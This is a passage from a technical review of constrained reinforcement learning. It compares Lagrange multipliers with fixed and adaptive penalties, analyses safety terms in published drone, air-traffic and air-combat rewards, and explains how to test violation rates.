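|---|---|---|
| Succeeds safely | 1.29 | 0.380 |
| Fails safely | −0.77 | 0.377 |
| Succeeds but breaks the limit | −0.77 | −2.65 |

At w = 1,000, success and failure have nearly the same effect on the update. In a group without violations, the same success and failure would differ by 2 points.

#### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed what this does to Lagrange multipliers. The usual approach combines the reward and the costs into one number and then standardises it. They show that this is equivalent to standardising each component separately and giving it the weight

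λ_k × σ_k / σ_S

where σ_k is the standard deviation of component k within the group and σ_S is that of the combined reward. The real weight therefore depends on how much the attempts happen to vary. Changing one multiplier also changes σ_S, and with it the influence of the task reward and every other cost.

Dividing by σ_S scales every term within a group equally, so it doesn't change the balance between those terms. The distortion arises because σ_S differs between groups, as the example with w = 1,000 shows.

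They fix this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before multiplying by the weights and adding them up. In the eight-attempt example with equal task rewards, the violating attempt now scores −2.65λ, so the multiplier matters again. In the example with four successes, a reward weight of 0.8 and a cost weight of 0.2 give the violating success 0.27 and a safe failure −0.72. With both weights at 0.5, they score −0.82 and −0.31, so the safe failure ranks higher.

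Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective. For example, a lone violator in a group of eight loses 2.65λ, while each violator loses only λ if half the group breaks the limit.

They first compared the two versions in a grid world with lava and a battery that needed recharging. With fixed weights and the usual approach, a lava weight of 0.01 already reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum. This is probably because the goal reward was often the same for a whole group, leaving lava as the only difference between attempts. Separate standardisation gave more gradual control and a higher success rate.

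With learned multipliers and a target of 1% for each cost, the usual approach pushed both violation rates close to zero early in training. Separate standardisation let them rise towards 1%, and the results varied less between runs. This suits a designer who sees 1% as an allowance to use, but one who wants as few violations as possible should set a lower target.

#### Results on driving and mathematics

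In a driving test, Girgis and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path from real road scenes. They required it to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The benchmark scores each scene from 0 to 1, and a failure on any of the three reduces the scene's score to zero. The synthetic scenes are harder because they start the car from a disturbed position.

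| Training | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Tuned fixed weights, combined first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Tuned fixed weights, standardised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Multipliers, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, standardised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Multipliers with PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

PPO is an older algorithm that does train a value network. The researchers chose both sets of fixed weights based on the model's initial weaknesses, but both left the model worse than before. Separate standardisation improved the results with fixed weights and with multipliers.

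However, the multipliers did not achieve the 99% targets on the test scenes. With separate standardisation, the car stayed within the drivable area in 93% of real scenes and 83% of synthetic ones, up from 79% and 76% before training.

Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics problems, with a reward for short answers and constraints on correctness and format. Among the models with 7 billion parameters, the one trained with combined rewards got 73% of the problems right, using an average of 120 tokens (pieces of text). Separate standardisation got 89% right with an average of 257 tokens. PPO with multipliers also got 89% right but used 328. With smaller models, separate standardisation gave more correct answers than either alternative.

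### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues apply their objections to fixed penalties, such as the trade-offs that no weight can reach, to deep learning in general. One example is a language model that must never produce unsafe responses. Training with a fixed penalty may result in a model that gives slightly more helpful answers but also a few unsafe ones, and the training objective doesn't show this trade-off.

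In the classification task where none of their fixed weights landed on the target, they tried a multiplier, using the same 20 values as its step size. The values spanned six orders of magnitude, and 15 of them landed on the target. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

They concede that a finer search might well have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15. They argue that a poor step size only slows the search for the right solution, while a poor weight changes the problem being solved. The multiplier made each run about 5% slower on this task and less than 2% slower on a larger one.

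Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences. They also concede that a fixed penalty is easy to add to standard training and often gives adequate results, but they argue that an acceptable trade-off isn't the same as meeting a requirement.

A more serious objection is that constrained training can be noisy, oscillate or diverge. In their own example with cosines and sines, an ordinary multiplier does not converge, so they had to damp its updates. They reply that this calls for better constrained methods, since the penalised problem is just as noisy and moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. This reply is only partly convincing, because a fixed weight at least keeps the learner's objective constant, and damping adds another setting to tune.

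The last objection is that a model can satisfy a constraint in training and break it on new data, as the driving results suggest. Ramirez and colleagues answer that penalties have the same weakness. They are right, but a constraint in the training objective still doesn't replace testing.

#### Penalties that apply only above the target

Their criticism does not cover every penalty. They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a system exceeds its limit. For the drone's 1% target, such a penalty would be

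w × max(0, violation rate − 0.01)

An ordinary indicator penalty applies to every violation, including those within the allowance, so the drone hits the 1% target exactly only when w = 0.75. With the classical form, any w above 0.75 works, because the penalty stops once the rate reaches 1%. If the target is zero, the two penalties are the same.

The classical form depends on the average over many flights, so the designer must add it to the training objective instead of the reward for each step. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses this approach for language models trained on human feedback, with a fixed weight that applies only while the expected safety cost exceeds its threshold. To guarantee that the excess stays below ε, the paper's theory requires a weight of at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest reward. For example, if R_max is 10 and ε is 0.01, the weight must be at least 1,000.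 In practice, the method uses a moderate fixed weight, so the guarantee may not hold.

### Penalties and multipliers in benchmarks

In tests on simulated robots, multipliers do not consistently outperform penalties. *CSPO* compares 12 methods on nine tasks, in which robots have to run without exceeding a speed limit or reach goals without entering hazards. Each task limits the average cost per episode to 25. The table gives the number of tasks in which each selected method was within this cost limit at the end of training.

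| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 5 of 9 |
| CPPO-PID | Damped multiplier | 5 of 9 |
| IPO | Logarithmic barrier | 1 of 9 |
| EPO | Adaptive penalty | 8 of 9 |
| CSPO | Multiplier plus a penalty above the limit | 9 of 9 |

Several results exceeded the cost limit only slightly. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 25.5 in one task and 25.8 in another, and EPO exceeded the limit only once, with a cost of 25.2. In the five tasks where both methods kept to the limit, EPO had the higher return in two and PPO-Lagrangian in three. The type of penalty evidently matters more than whether a method uses penalties or multipliers.

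CSPO, the paper's own method, combines the two. While the cost is above the limit, CSPO adds a penalty to the multiplier's effect, so it can respond before the multiplier catches up. The correction is stronger where changing the policy has little effect on the cost, and weaker where a small change has a large effect and could overshoot. The correction also depends on a setting that the researchers fixed at 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, although they also propose a rule that adjusts it automatically.

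Multipliers also had mixed results in older benchmarks. *GUARD* (2023) found that they were the safest group of methods overall but had difficulty earning reward on robot arms. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) called them a dependable baseline with limitations. In one of its tests, several agents jointly controlled a four-legged robot. Adding a multiplier cut the cost from 894 to zero, but also the return from 4,260 to 2,423.

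#### Oscillating multipliers

The overshoot in the drone example can turn into a cycle. While the multiplier is too high, the drone flies too cautiously. The multiplier then falls until the drone gains more reward from violations than it loses in penalties. By the time the multiplier has risen enough to stop the violations, the drone has committed many more.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the oscillation with control theory. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past differences from the target, so it stays high after the violations have stopped. They add a term proportional to the current difference, which disappears as soon as the system meets the target, and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing. These terms reduced the oscillation and gave the best results at the time on a standard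 benchmark.

Other researchers had less success with it. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to reduce the remaining oscillation with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Its equations include the two earlier methods as special cases.

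Using a different multiplier for each state can make the problem worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network that predicts these multipliers may wrongly penalise safe states close to a hazard, and may forget the penalty for a dangerous state once the policy stops visiting it. It proposes adding a quadratic penalty that reacts immediately, while the network is still adjusting.

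#### Constraints that hold only on average

A multiplier responds to an average over many steps or episodes, so many good episodes can offset a few very bad ones. *Saute RL* measured this on a simulated car that drives past hazards to a goal. The table shows the average safety cost per episode and the costs that 10% and 1% of episodes exceeded.

| Method | Average | Exceeded by 10% | Exceeded by 1% |
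|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier with the terms from Stooke and colleagues | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Saute RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The extra terms lowered the average, but the worst 1% of episodes were worse than with no constraint. Saute RL, which includes the remaining safety budget in the state, avoided nearly all costs with similar task performance. These results come from training, so they include early policies as well as finished ones.

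If the drone's operator cares about whole flights, the multiplier should respond to the share of flights that break the limit, not the share of seconds.

### Adaptive penalties

Recent penalty methods try to avoid the abrupt change at the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start to influence the policy before it exceeds its allowance. If x is the expected cost minus the limit, their method, IP3O, adds this penalty to the training objective:

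η · x when x ≥ 0

η · α(exp(x/α) − 1) when x < 0

The penalty grows in proportion to the excess above the limit. Below the limit, the penalty is negative, so the policy gets a bonus for staying there. The bonus levels off at ηα, which prevents the policy from giving up the task to become ever safer.

Hazra and colleagues prove that the method finds a solution to the constrained problem if η is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. The bonus makes this doubtful when η is strictly larger, because lowering the cost just inside the limit then gains more bonus than it loses in task reward. If λ is the correct multiplier and the task reward changes linearly with the cost, the best policy has a cost α ln(η/λ) below the limit. With a limit of 25, α = 0.5 and η = 2λ, that cost is 24.65, so the error is small.

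In their tests against both multiplier and penalty methods, IP3O had the fewest cost violations overall on two of three sets of robot tasks and came close to the best on the third. But they used a different α for each set (0.5, 0.1 and 1.0). On two of the running tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased the reward but led to frequent violations. The designer therefore still has to tune the trade-off between reward and violations by hand.

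Other methods adjust the penalty during training. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle whose battery charge had to end each 3,605-step trip close to a target. They used a Lagrange multiplier and a second penalty that increased by a fixed factor whenever too few trips in a batch met the target, and decreased otherwise.

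The method compares trips within a group, much as GRPO does, but subtracts the second penalty after standardising the scores, so standardisation can't cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Rownak and colleagues also set a minimum for the standard deviation, so that tiny differences between nearly identical trips don't produce huge scores.

Their controller met the battery target 75.4% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a multiplier. Its return was within 3.7% of the best possible value, which they calculated separately by dynamic programming. Removing either the multiplier or the second penalty worsened the results.

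## Checking published flight rewards

A reviewer can check a published safety penalty with simple arithmetic, as long as the paper gives the threshold, the size of the penalty, the scale of the task reward, the charging rule and the discount factor. Four rewards from flight simulations show what such a check can find:

- *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* trains a drone to catch another drone.
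- Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, train an aircraft to reach a waypoint through busy airspace.
- Cao (2025), in *Light Aircraft Game*, compares two learning algorithms in an air-combat simulator of that name.
- Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's entry in a 2020 contest between programs that flew simulated F-16s.

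| Reward | Threshold | Penalty | Task reward | Charging rule | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone interception | 2,000 ft | 2,000 | −1 to 0 per step, +2,000 for a catch | Once, ending the episode | 0.99 for two of three algorithms |
| Air traffic | 10 km separation, 0.2 km for a collision | 0.5, and 1 for a collision | +1 for arrival, −0.001 per step | Per loss of separation; a collision ends the episode | 0.99 |
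| Light Aircraft Game | Not stated | Two altitude terms of up to 1, and 200 for a crash | +200 for a win, plus a position reward of unstated size | While the aircraft is low, and once for a crash | Not stated |
| AlphaDogfight | 1,300 ft, for a limit of 1,000 ft | Up to 4 | About −1 to 1 per step for position, up to 5 for aim | Every step | 0.99 |

### Drone interception

The pursuing drone loses up to 1 point per step, depending on its distance from the target, until the chase ends. Rewards that are negative at every step can make an early crash the best policy, so the first check is whether the drone gains by dropping below 2,000 feet immediately. It does not, because with γ = 0.99 the discounted step penalties total less than 100 however long the chase lasts, while the penalty for the breach is 2,000.

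The paper gives this γ for two algorithms, TQC and SAC, but not for the third, DreamerV3, which ran on default settings. The conclusion holds for almost any γ. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, so the step penalties total less than 2,000 even without discounting. If the learner treats the step limit as a cut-off rather than the end of the task, it also counts penalties beyond the limit, but the discounted total can exceed 2,000 only if γ is above 0.9995.

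Without discounting, however, the margin is small. If a designer also doubled the episode length, a drone that could not catch its target would get a higher return by breaching the floor immediately.

The penalty is still a price, because a catch earns as much as a breach costs. The drone makes 12 decisions per second, so at γ = 0.99 a reward loses half its value in less than six seconds. Suppose the drone can catch the target safely in 69 steps, which is worth at most 1,000 now. It could instead try a dive that either catches the target at once, with probability p, or breaches the floor. The dive is worth

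2,000p − 2,000(1 − p)

which exceeds 1,000 when p is above 0.75. An optimal learner would therefore accept a risk of almost 25% of breaching the floor in order to finish six seconds sooner.

A catch also ends the episode, so a drone that catches its target during a dive it cannot pull out of gets the full 2,000 and avoids the penalty for the breach that would have followed. This does no harm here, because the floor only protects the simulator. Anyone who reuses the reward for a real altitude limit should keep the simulation running after the catch, or penalise unrecoverable dives directly.

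#### What the returns reveal

The paper reports average returns but not the number of breaches. Returns alone can be ambiguous because a breach in the first second and a flight that stays far from the target until time runs out both score about −2,000.

For one algorithm, DreamerV3, the standard deviations are small enough to rule out any breach of the floor in the tests without wind or sensor noise. Its mean reward was between 1,849 and 1,909 against each of four evasion strategies, over 100 flights per strategy, and the standard deviation was never above 98. A single breach in 100 flights would have raised it above 380.

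SAC did much worse, averaging 27 against the first evasion strategy with a standard deviation of 1,987, which means about half of its flights failed. The figures don't show how many of those failures were breaches. The designers also keep their aircraft model confidential and give the chase altitudes only in normalised units, so readers can't tell how close to the floor the drones usually flew.

### Air traffic

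Li and colleagues simulate an aircraft that must stay at least 10 km from any other aircraft at the same flight level. A *loss of separation* carries a penalty of 0.5, and the flight continues. Coming within 0.2 km counts as a collision, which carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. The reward for arriving is 1, and the penalty for running out of time is typically 0.5.

A flight that loses separation once and then arrives therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 before step penalties. The table includes those penalties for a typical flight of 300 steps and a limit of 1,000 steps.

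| Outcome | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|
| Arrival with no loss of separation | 0.7 |
| Arrival after one loss of separation | 0.2 |
| Arrival after four losses of separation | −1.3 |
| Time runs out, with no loss of separation | −1.5 |

An aircraft that breaks the separation rule four times and arrives scores higher than one that keeps to the rule and never arrives. The penalty therefore only lowers the score, and the reward for arriving can outweigh it.

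Discounting makes this price depend on where the aircraft is. Suppose it is m steps from its waypoint and can avoid a loss of separation only by a detour of n extra steps. Breaking the rule now gives the higher return when

1.1 × γᵐ × (1 − γⁿ) > 0.5

The 1.1 is the arrival reward of 1 plus the 0.1 that endless step penalties would add up to. Very close to the waypoint, the aircraft should break the rule if obeying it would take a detour of more than 60 steps, or half an hour at the stated 30 seconds per step. More than 78 steps away, discounting makes the arrival reward too small for a detour of any length to justify a violation.

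#### Two versions of the reward

These calculations use the list of reward settings in the description of the experiments. The equations earlier in the paper define a different reward.

| Term | List of settings | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of separation | 0.5 per event | 0.5 per step for each aircraft that is too close |
| Distance to the waypoint | None | The squared distance, at every step |
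| Time | 0.001 per step | 0.01 per step |

The reported results can't come from the list. In light traffic, every flight using Diffusion-AC, the method Li and colleagues propose, reached its waypoint, taking 258 steps on average. Under the list, the reward for reaching the goal would average about +0.74, but the reported average is −96.44. A distance penalty of about 0.37 per step would explain the gap. The paper doesn't give the units of distance, so readers can't calculate the penalty directly.

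If the distance penalty applied, the penalty for losing separation was much smaller relative to delay. An average step of flight would then carry a penalty of about 0.38, so the penalty for one step of lost separation would equal at most 1.3 steps of delay. An optimal learner would break the separation rule for one step to save two average steps of flight, whereas under the list it would need to save at least 60.

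The equations also reintroduce the incentive to crash early. At 0.38 per step and γ = 0.99, a flight of 258 steps accumulates a discounted penalty of about 35. A collision adds a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, so the best policy would be to find another aircraft and fly into it. The trained aircraft didn't do this. Even in heavy traffic, only 1.2% of Diffusion-AC's flights ended in a collision. The learner may never have discovered that colliding gave a smaller total penalty, since it had to come within 200 metres of another aircraft to register a collision.

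The paper may also leave out terms that the actual reward had. In medium traffic, 0.7% of Diffusion-AC's flights lost separation, and the safety part of the reward averaged −1.04 over all flights. That is a penalty of about 149 points per flight that lost separation. At 0.5 points per step, such a flight would need almost 300 steps in violation, but the average successful flight lasted only 279 steps.

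It is also unclear how the penalty is applied. According to the simulation settings, a flight continues after a loss of separation. In the description of training, however, the separation distance is a threshold for ending the episode, and it rises from 4.5 km to 10 km as training proceeds. If a loss of separation did end training flights, the aircraft could not have learned to accept one in order to arrive.

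#### Safety results and sampling

The measured rates show that the safety terms contributed little to the total reward. Li and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 flights per traffic level. The table compares Diffusion-AC with PPO in heavy traffic, with 48 other aircraft.

| Method | Arrivals | Flights with a loss of separation | Collisions | Goal reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
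| Diffusion-AC | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | −95.80 | −1.98 |
| PPO | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | −98.05 | −2.14 |

PPO had more than five times as many collisions as Diffusion-AC, but its safety reward was only 0.16 lower, out of a total of about 100. PPO also finished training with a slightly higher combined reward, so someone choosing between the two by training reward would have picked the more dangerous one.

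The simulator may also miss collisions because its steps are long. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 800 km/h, get 13 km closer every 30 seconds. If the simulator compares their positions only once per step, it will find them within 0.2 km of each other in about 3% of exact head-on collisions and count the rest as losses of separation at most. The stated 30 seconds may be wrong, because 258 such steps take more than two hours, and an aircraft at 800 km/h could cross the airspace diagonally in 42 minutes. The controlled aircraft's speed limits might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't give them.

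### Light Aircraft Game

Cao describes two altitude terms, each between −1 and 0. One penalises an aircraft for flying too slowly below a "safe" altitude, and the other penalises it for descending below a "danger" altitude. The aircraft receives −200 for crashing or being shot down and +200 for shooting down an opponent. A further reward depends on its position relative to its opponent.

The paper doesn't give either altitude in metres. It also omits the discount factor, the step and episode lengths, and the size of the position reward, so a reviewer can only work out the conditions under which the penalties would fail.

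If both altitude terms apply in full at every step, the penalty for flying low is 2 per step, or a discounted total of 2/(1 − γ) if it continues forever. This exceeds the crash penalty of 200 when γ is above 0.99. Most aircraft can climb to avoid the altitude penalty, so the comparison matters mainly for one that is damaged, out of energy or trapped. The position reward can also be negative, which could make crashing early give a higher return even at a lower γ.

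Under these altitude terms, an aircraft that can climb may still score more by flying low. One win offsets 100 steps at the maximum altitude penalty. If flying low raises the chance of a win by 10 percentage points, it is worth 20 points, so an optimal learner would accept the maximum penalty for up to 10 steps. Without the step length, we can't tell whether that is a fraction of a second or a minute.

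The crash penalty also doesn't deter risky dives when an aircraft is about to be shot down. The aircraft loses 200 whether it crashes or is shot down, so its expected reward is higher if it tries a dive that might save it, however likely it is to crash. A designer who considers a crash worse than a defeat needs to give the crash a larger penalty.

Cao reports average rewards but no crash counts. In the unarmed version of the game, one algorithm finished with an average of −96.68 against the standard opponent. Nobody can win 200 points in that version, so the result could mean that nearly half the flights crashed, or that none did and the aircraft kept getting into poor positions. All the reported averages are well above −200, so the average flight scored better than an immediate crash.

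The highest average reward, in the version with missiles, was 1,090. An aircraft never faces more than two opponents, so wins can account for at most 400 of this. Most of the rest presumably came from the position reward, whose scale the paper doesn't give. The crash penalty was therefore small by comparison.

### The AlphaDogfight minimum altitude

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an aircraft lost the match if it went below the *hard deck*, set at 1,000 feet (305 metres). The simulator set the aircraft's health to zero, as if the opponent had destroyed it. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' account of the contest, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that rewards built on expert knowledge often encourage unintended behaviour, but they don't report how often aircraft went below the hard deck.

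Pope and colleagues used three flying policies, which controlled the aircraft 50 times per second, and a *selector*, which chose between them 10 times per second. They included the same altitude term in the rewards for all three policies and for the selector that they entered. With h as the height in feet, it is

r_deck = −4 / (1 + e^((h − 1300)/20))

| Height | Deck term per step |
|---|---|
| 1,400 ft | −0.03 |
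| 1,340 ft | −0.48 |
| 1,300 ft | −2.00 |
| 1,260 ft | −3.52 |
| 1,200 ft | −3.97 |
| 1,000 ft | −4.00 |

This is an indicator penalty with a slightly rounded edge, and its threshold is 300 feet above the real limit. Unlike the altitude term in Seong and Shim's dogfighting reward, the penalty doesn't depend on how fast the aircraft is descending, so the margin is too small for a steep dive. Even with a net upward acceleration of 8 g, an aircraft descending at 500 feet per second needs at least 486 feet to level off. At that acceleration, 300 feet is enough only if the aircraft is descending at less than about 390 feet per second.

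#### No penalty for losing

The published rewards contain no term for losing the match. If a breach also ended the training episode, an aircraft in a bad position could gain by diving through the deck.

Suppose an aircraft at 1,300 feet has an expected loss of 1 point per step for poor position for the rest of the match, a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. If it dives at 1,000 feet per second, it reaches the deck in 15 steps and loses up to 5 points on each, 4 for altitude and 1 for position. The losses then stop, at a discounted total of about 70. Diving gives the higher return whenever the descent is faster than about 680 feet per second.

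The selector uses the same γ but makes only 10 decisions per second, so it gives more weight to losses later in the match. If it receives its reward once per decision, the dive increases its return at any speed above about 135 feet per second. The selector can lose at most 1 point per step for position and 5 for being in the opponent's sights, so a single penalty of 600 for breaching the deck would remove the incentive to dive.

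#### A reversed separation term

Pope and colleagues also describe a penalty of up to 2 points per step for getting too close to the opponent from behind, with a threshold of 800 feet. The printed formula instead gives almost no penalty at 400 feet and the full 2 points at 3,000 feet, because it is missing the "1 −" that the deck term has.

This is probably a misprint, because in the final the aircraft tended to break off its attacks inside 800 feet, as the written description suggests it should. The printed formula for being in the opponent's sights also contains a double negative, which turns the intended penalty into a reward. Anyone who copied these formulas would train an aircraft on the wrong incentives.

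#### Reported breaches

Of the four papers, only Pope and colleagues' counts violations of an altitude limit. They tested 13 versions of their program in 100 matches against each of three opponents, 3,900 in total. Their programs lost 30 matches (0.8%) by breaching the deck. The opponents, an earlier version and two of the flying policies, breached it in another 86. About 3% of matches therefore ended with a breach, even though every aircraft had been trained with a penalty for flying low.

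The results don't show whether any of these breaches were deliberate dives of the kind described above. Pope and colleagues treated them as a lack of skill. When an opponent forced many breaches in training, they took this as a sign that the program needed a policy that flew better at low altitude. They also biased a quarter of the starting positions towards low altitude, which gave the learner more practice there.

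The version entered in the contest had no breaches in its 300 test matches. Another version, whose selector was trained without the deck term, had three, but so did one of the later versions, whose selector was trained with it. The comparison is weak because the selector without the deck term also lacked the penalty for pointing away from the opponent, and its three flying policies had still learned to avoid the deck.

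Pope and colleagues gave the selector its own altitude term because switching between flying policies could bring the aircraft too low, even though each policy had learned to stay above the deck when it flew the whole match.

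## Testing the trained policy and enforcing the limit outside the reward

Neither checking the reward on paper nor measuring total return shows how the trained drone flies. For example, on a ten-minute flight with w = 5, a drone that holds 35 metres throughout has an undiscounted return of 390, and so does one that cruises at 30 metres but spends six seconds just below the limit.

The designer therefore has to count violations separately. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports each method's return in testing, the share of testing steps with a violation, and the share of steps with a violation over the whole of training. The share in training matters most for a drone that learns on real flights.

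The count should use the operator's limit of 30 metres, not the indicator's threshold. If the designer has raised the threshold to 36 metres to allow for gusts, the drone aims for 36 and spends half its time below that height, but only about 0.1% below 30. The count should also use the true height, because an altimeter that reads too high can hide violations.

### Violation rate and the 3/n bound

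Suppose the drone breaks the limit on a fraction p of its flights. The chance that n independent flights are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So if n flights produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three. A designer who wants to claim a rate of at most 0.1% needs 3,000 clean flights, or 500 hours of flying at ten minutes each.

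That is feasible in a simulator, and perhaps with a small fleet, but rarer failures need far more testing. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour.

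The bound is easy to misuse:

- **Flights with a violation count.** If one flight in the test breaks the limit, the designer needs about 4,740 flights instead of 3,000 to claim 0.1%.
- **Repeated attempts weaken the test.** A policy that breaks the limit on exactly 0.1% of flights has a 5% chance of passing. If the designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.
- **Seconds can't replace flights.** Five ten-minute flights contain 3,000 seconds, but seconds within a flight share the same weather and battery, so they aren't independent.
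- **Each condition needs its own flights.** *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers the use of the rule in drug regulation, applies it to subgroups of patients as well. If only 300 of the 3,000 flights were windy, the bound for windy flights is 1%.

Research benchmarks usually run far fewer tests. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a standard protocol and tests each of three trained policies on 20 episodes. Even if all 60 episodes had no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 5%, or 14% for any one policy. The protocol is also less strict, because it counts a method as safe if its average cost stays within an allowance.

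Winkler and colleagues object that the rule ignores what people already know. In their example, none of 167 patients reacts badly to a new drug used in X-ray imaging, so the rule gives a bound of 1.8%. But the old drug caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors expect the new drug to be similar, a reasonable calculation that includes this expectation lowers the bound to 0.11%. A drone designer could use the record of an earlier policy in the same way, but only if the new policy is likely to behave similarly.

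### The lowest altitude of each flight

Suppose policies A and B each flew 3,000 test flights. A never went below 33 metres, while B came within 20 centimetres of the limit on 200 flights. Both pass the 3/n test. If the real drone's altimeter reads half a metre too high, A still keeps to the limit, but B breaks it on at least 6.7% of flights. The designer should plot the lowest true altitude of every flight and look closely at the worst ones.

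An average can hide these flights. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. The worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times that limit, depending on the algorithm and task. Most of the algorithms also exceeded the limit on average, but CPO's average cost was 19, within the limit, even though its worst episodes averaged 139.

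Stricter constraints made the worst episodes safe and kept the return high in two running tasks, but in navigation among many hazards, the return collapsed before the worst episodes came within the allowance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high-scoring. If most of the drone's flights are clean and complete the survey, a larger w may well remove the bad ones. If such flights are rare, the designer should probably change the route or the maximum speed first.

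The log should also record the longest unbroken time below the limit, because one long dip and many brief ones can add up to the same total time but usually have different causes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a similar measure.

### Retraining with half and double the weight

Retraining with w halved and doubled shows whether the penalty works as a firm limit or is traded off against the rest of the reward. The table gives the best policy at each weight when gusts have a standard deviation of 2 metres.

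| w | Height the drone aims for | Seconds below 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 35.6 m | 0.26% |
| 5 | 36.1 m | 0.12% |
| 10 | 36.5 m | 0.06% |

Here each doubling of w roughly halves the violation rate, so w sets a trade-off between violations and the rest of the reward. An operator who needs a particular rate should set it as a target and let training adjust w. In still air, all three weights would give a height of 30 metres and no violations. If violations occur but changing w doesn't affect their rate, the cause is probably the threshold, the rule for applying the penalty or incomplete training. If doubling w makes the return collapse, w may already be near the largest value the learner can handle.

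Differences between training runs can easily hide these effects. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained ten agents per setup, each from a different random seed, and cited earlier advice to use at least five. With five seeds per weight, this test takes 15 training runs.

The designer shouldn't choose a weight just because it gives the highest return. Knox and colleagues warn that tuning a reward by trial and error to improve performance has unexamined consequences. They recommend using observed behaviour only to make the reward a better measure of the outcomes people want, or to tune a separate shaping term.

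### Stronger gusts and larger sensor errors

Next, the designer should test the policy in conditions worse than those it trained in, without retraining it. The table shows the share of seconds a drone spends below 30 metres when it keeps aiming for 36 metres on its altimeter.

| Standard deviation of gusts | Accurate altimeter | Altimeter reads 3 m too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m, as in training | 0.1% | 6.7% |
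| 3 m | 2.3% | 16% |
| 4 m | 6.7% | 23% |

The designer should test gusts and altimeter errors together, because testing them separately would miss the worst results. The designer should increase both until the violation rate becomes unacceptable, then compare those levels with the worst the operator expects in flight. If they are close, the operator can ground the drone in strong wind, or the designer can retrain the policy with stronger gusts or a wider margin.

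### Repeating the tests after a change

Raising the task reward can make an existing penalty too small. Suppose customers want sharper pictures, so the designer multiplies the task reward by 10 and leaves w at 5. The best policy depends only on the ratio of the task reward to the penalty, so this has the same effect as cutting w to 0.5. With gusts of 2 metres, the drone now aims for 34.3 metres and spends 1.6% of the time below the limit, up from 0.12%.

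If the designer multiplies only the task reward by 20, the drone scores highest by ignoring the limit. Flying just above the ground scores 20 − 5 = 15 per second, compared with 14 at 30 metres. Multiplying w by 20 as well restores the original trade-off, but the larger rewards can still change training, so the new policy needs testing too.

Other changes call for new tests. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post about calculations like Kalra and Paddock's, that every software update or change in operating conditions may invalidate earlier experience. For the drone, such changes include a new camera, a different control rate or another round of training. Because of this risk, a designer can't rely fully on an earlier policy's clean record.

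### From symptoms to causes

The table links common test results to the design choices most likely to explain them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Design choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Long dips below the limit | The penalty applies only on entry, so climbing back earns nothing | Charge the penalty at every step |
| Frequent brief dips | The drone flies too close to the limit for the gusts | Threshold margin, or w if training included the gusts |
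| Hovering without finishing | Staying in the air earns more than finishing | Survival bonus and finishing bonus |
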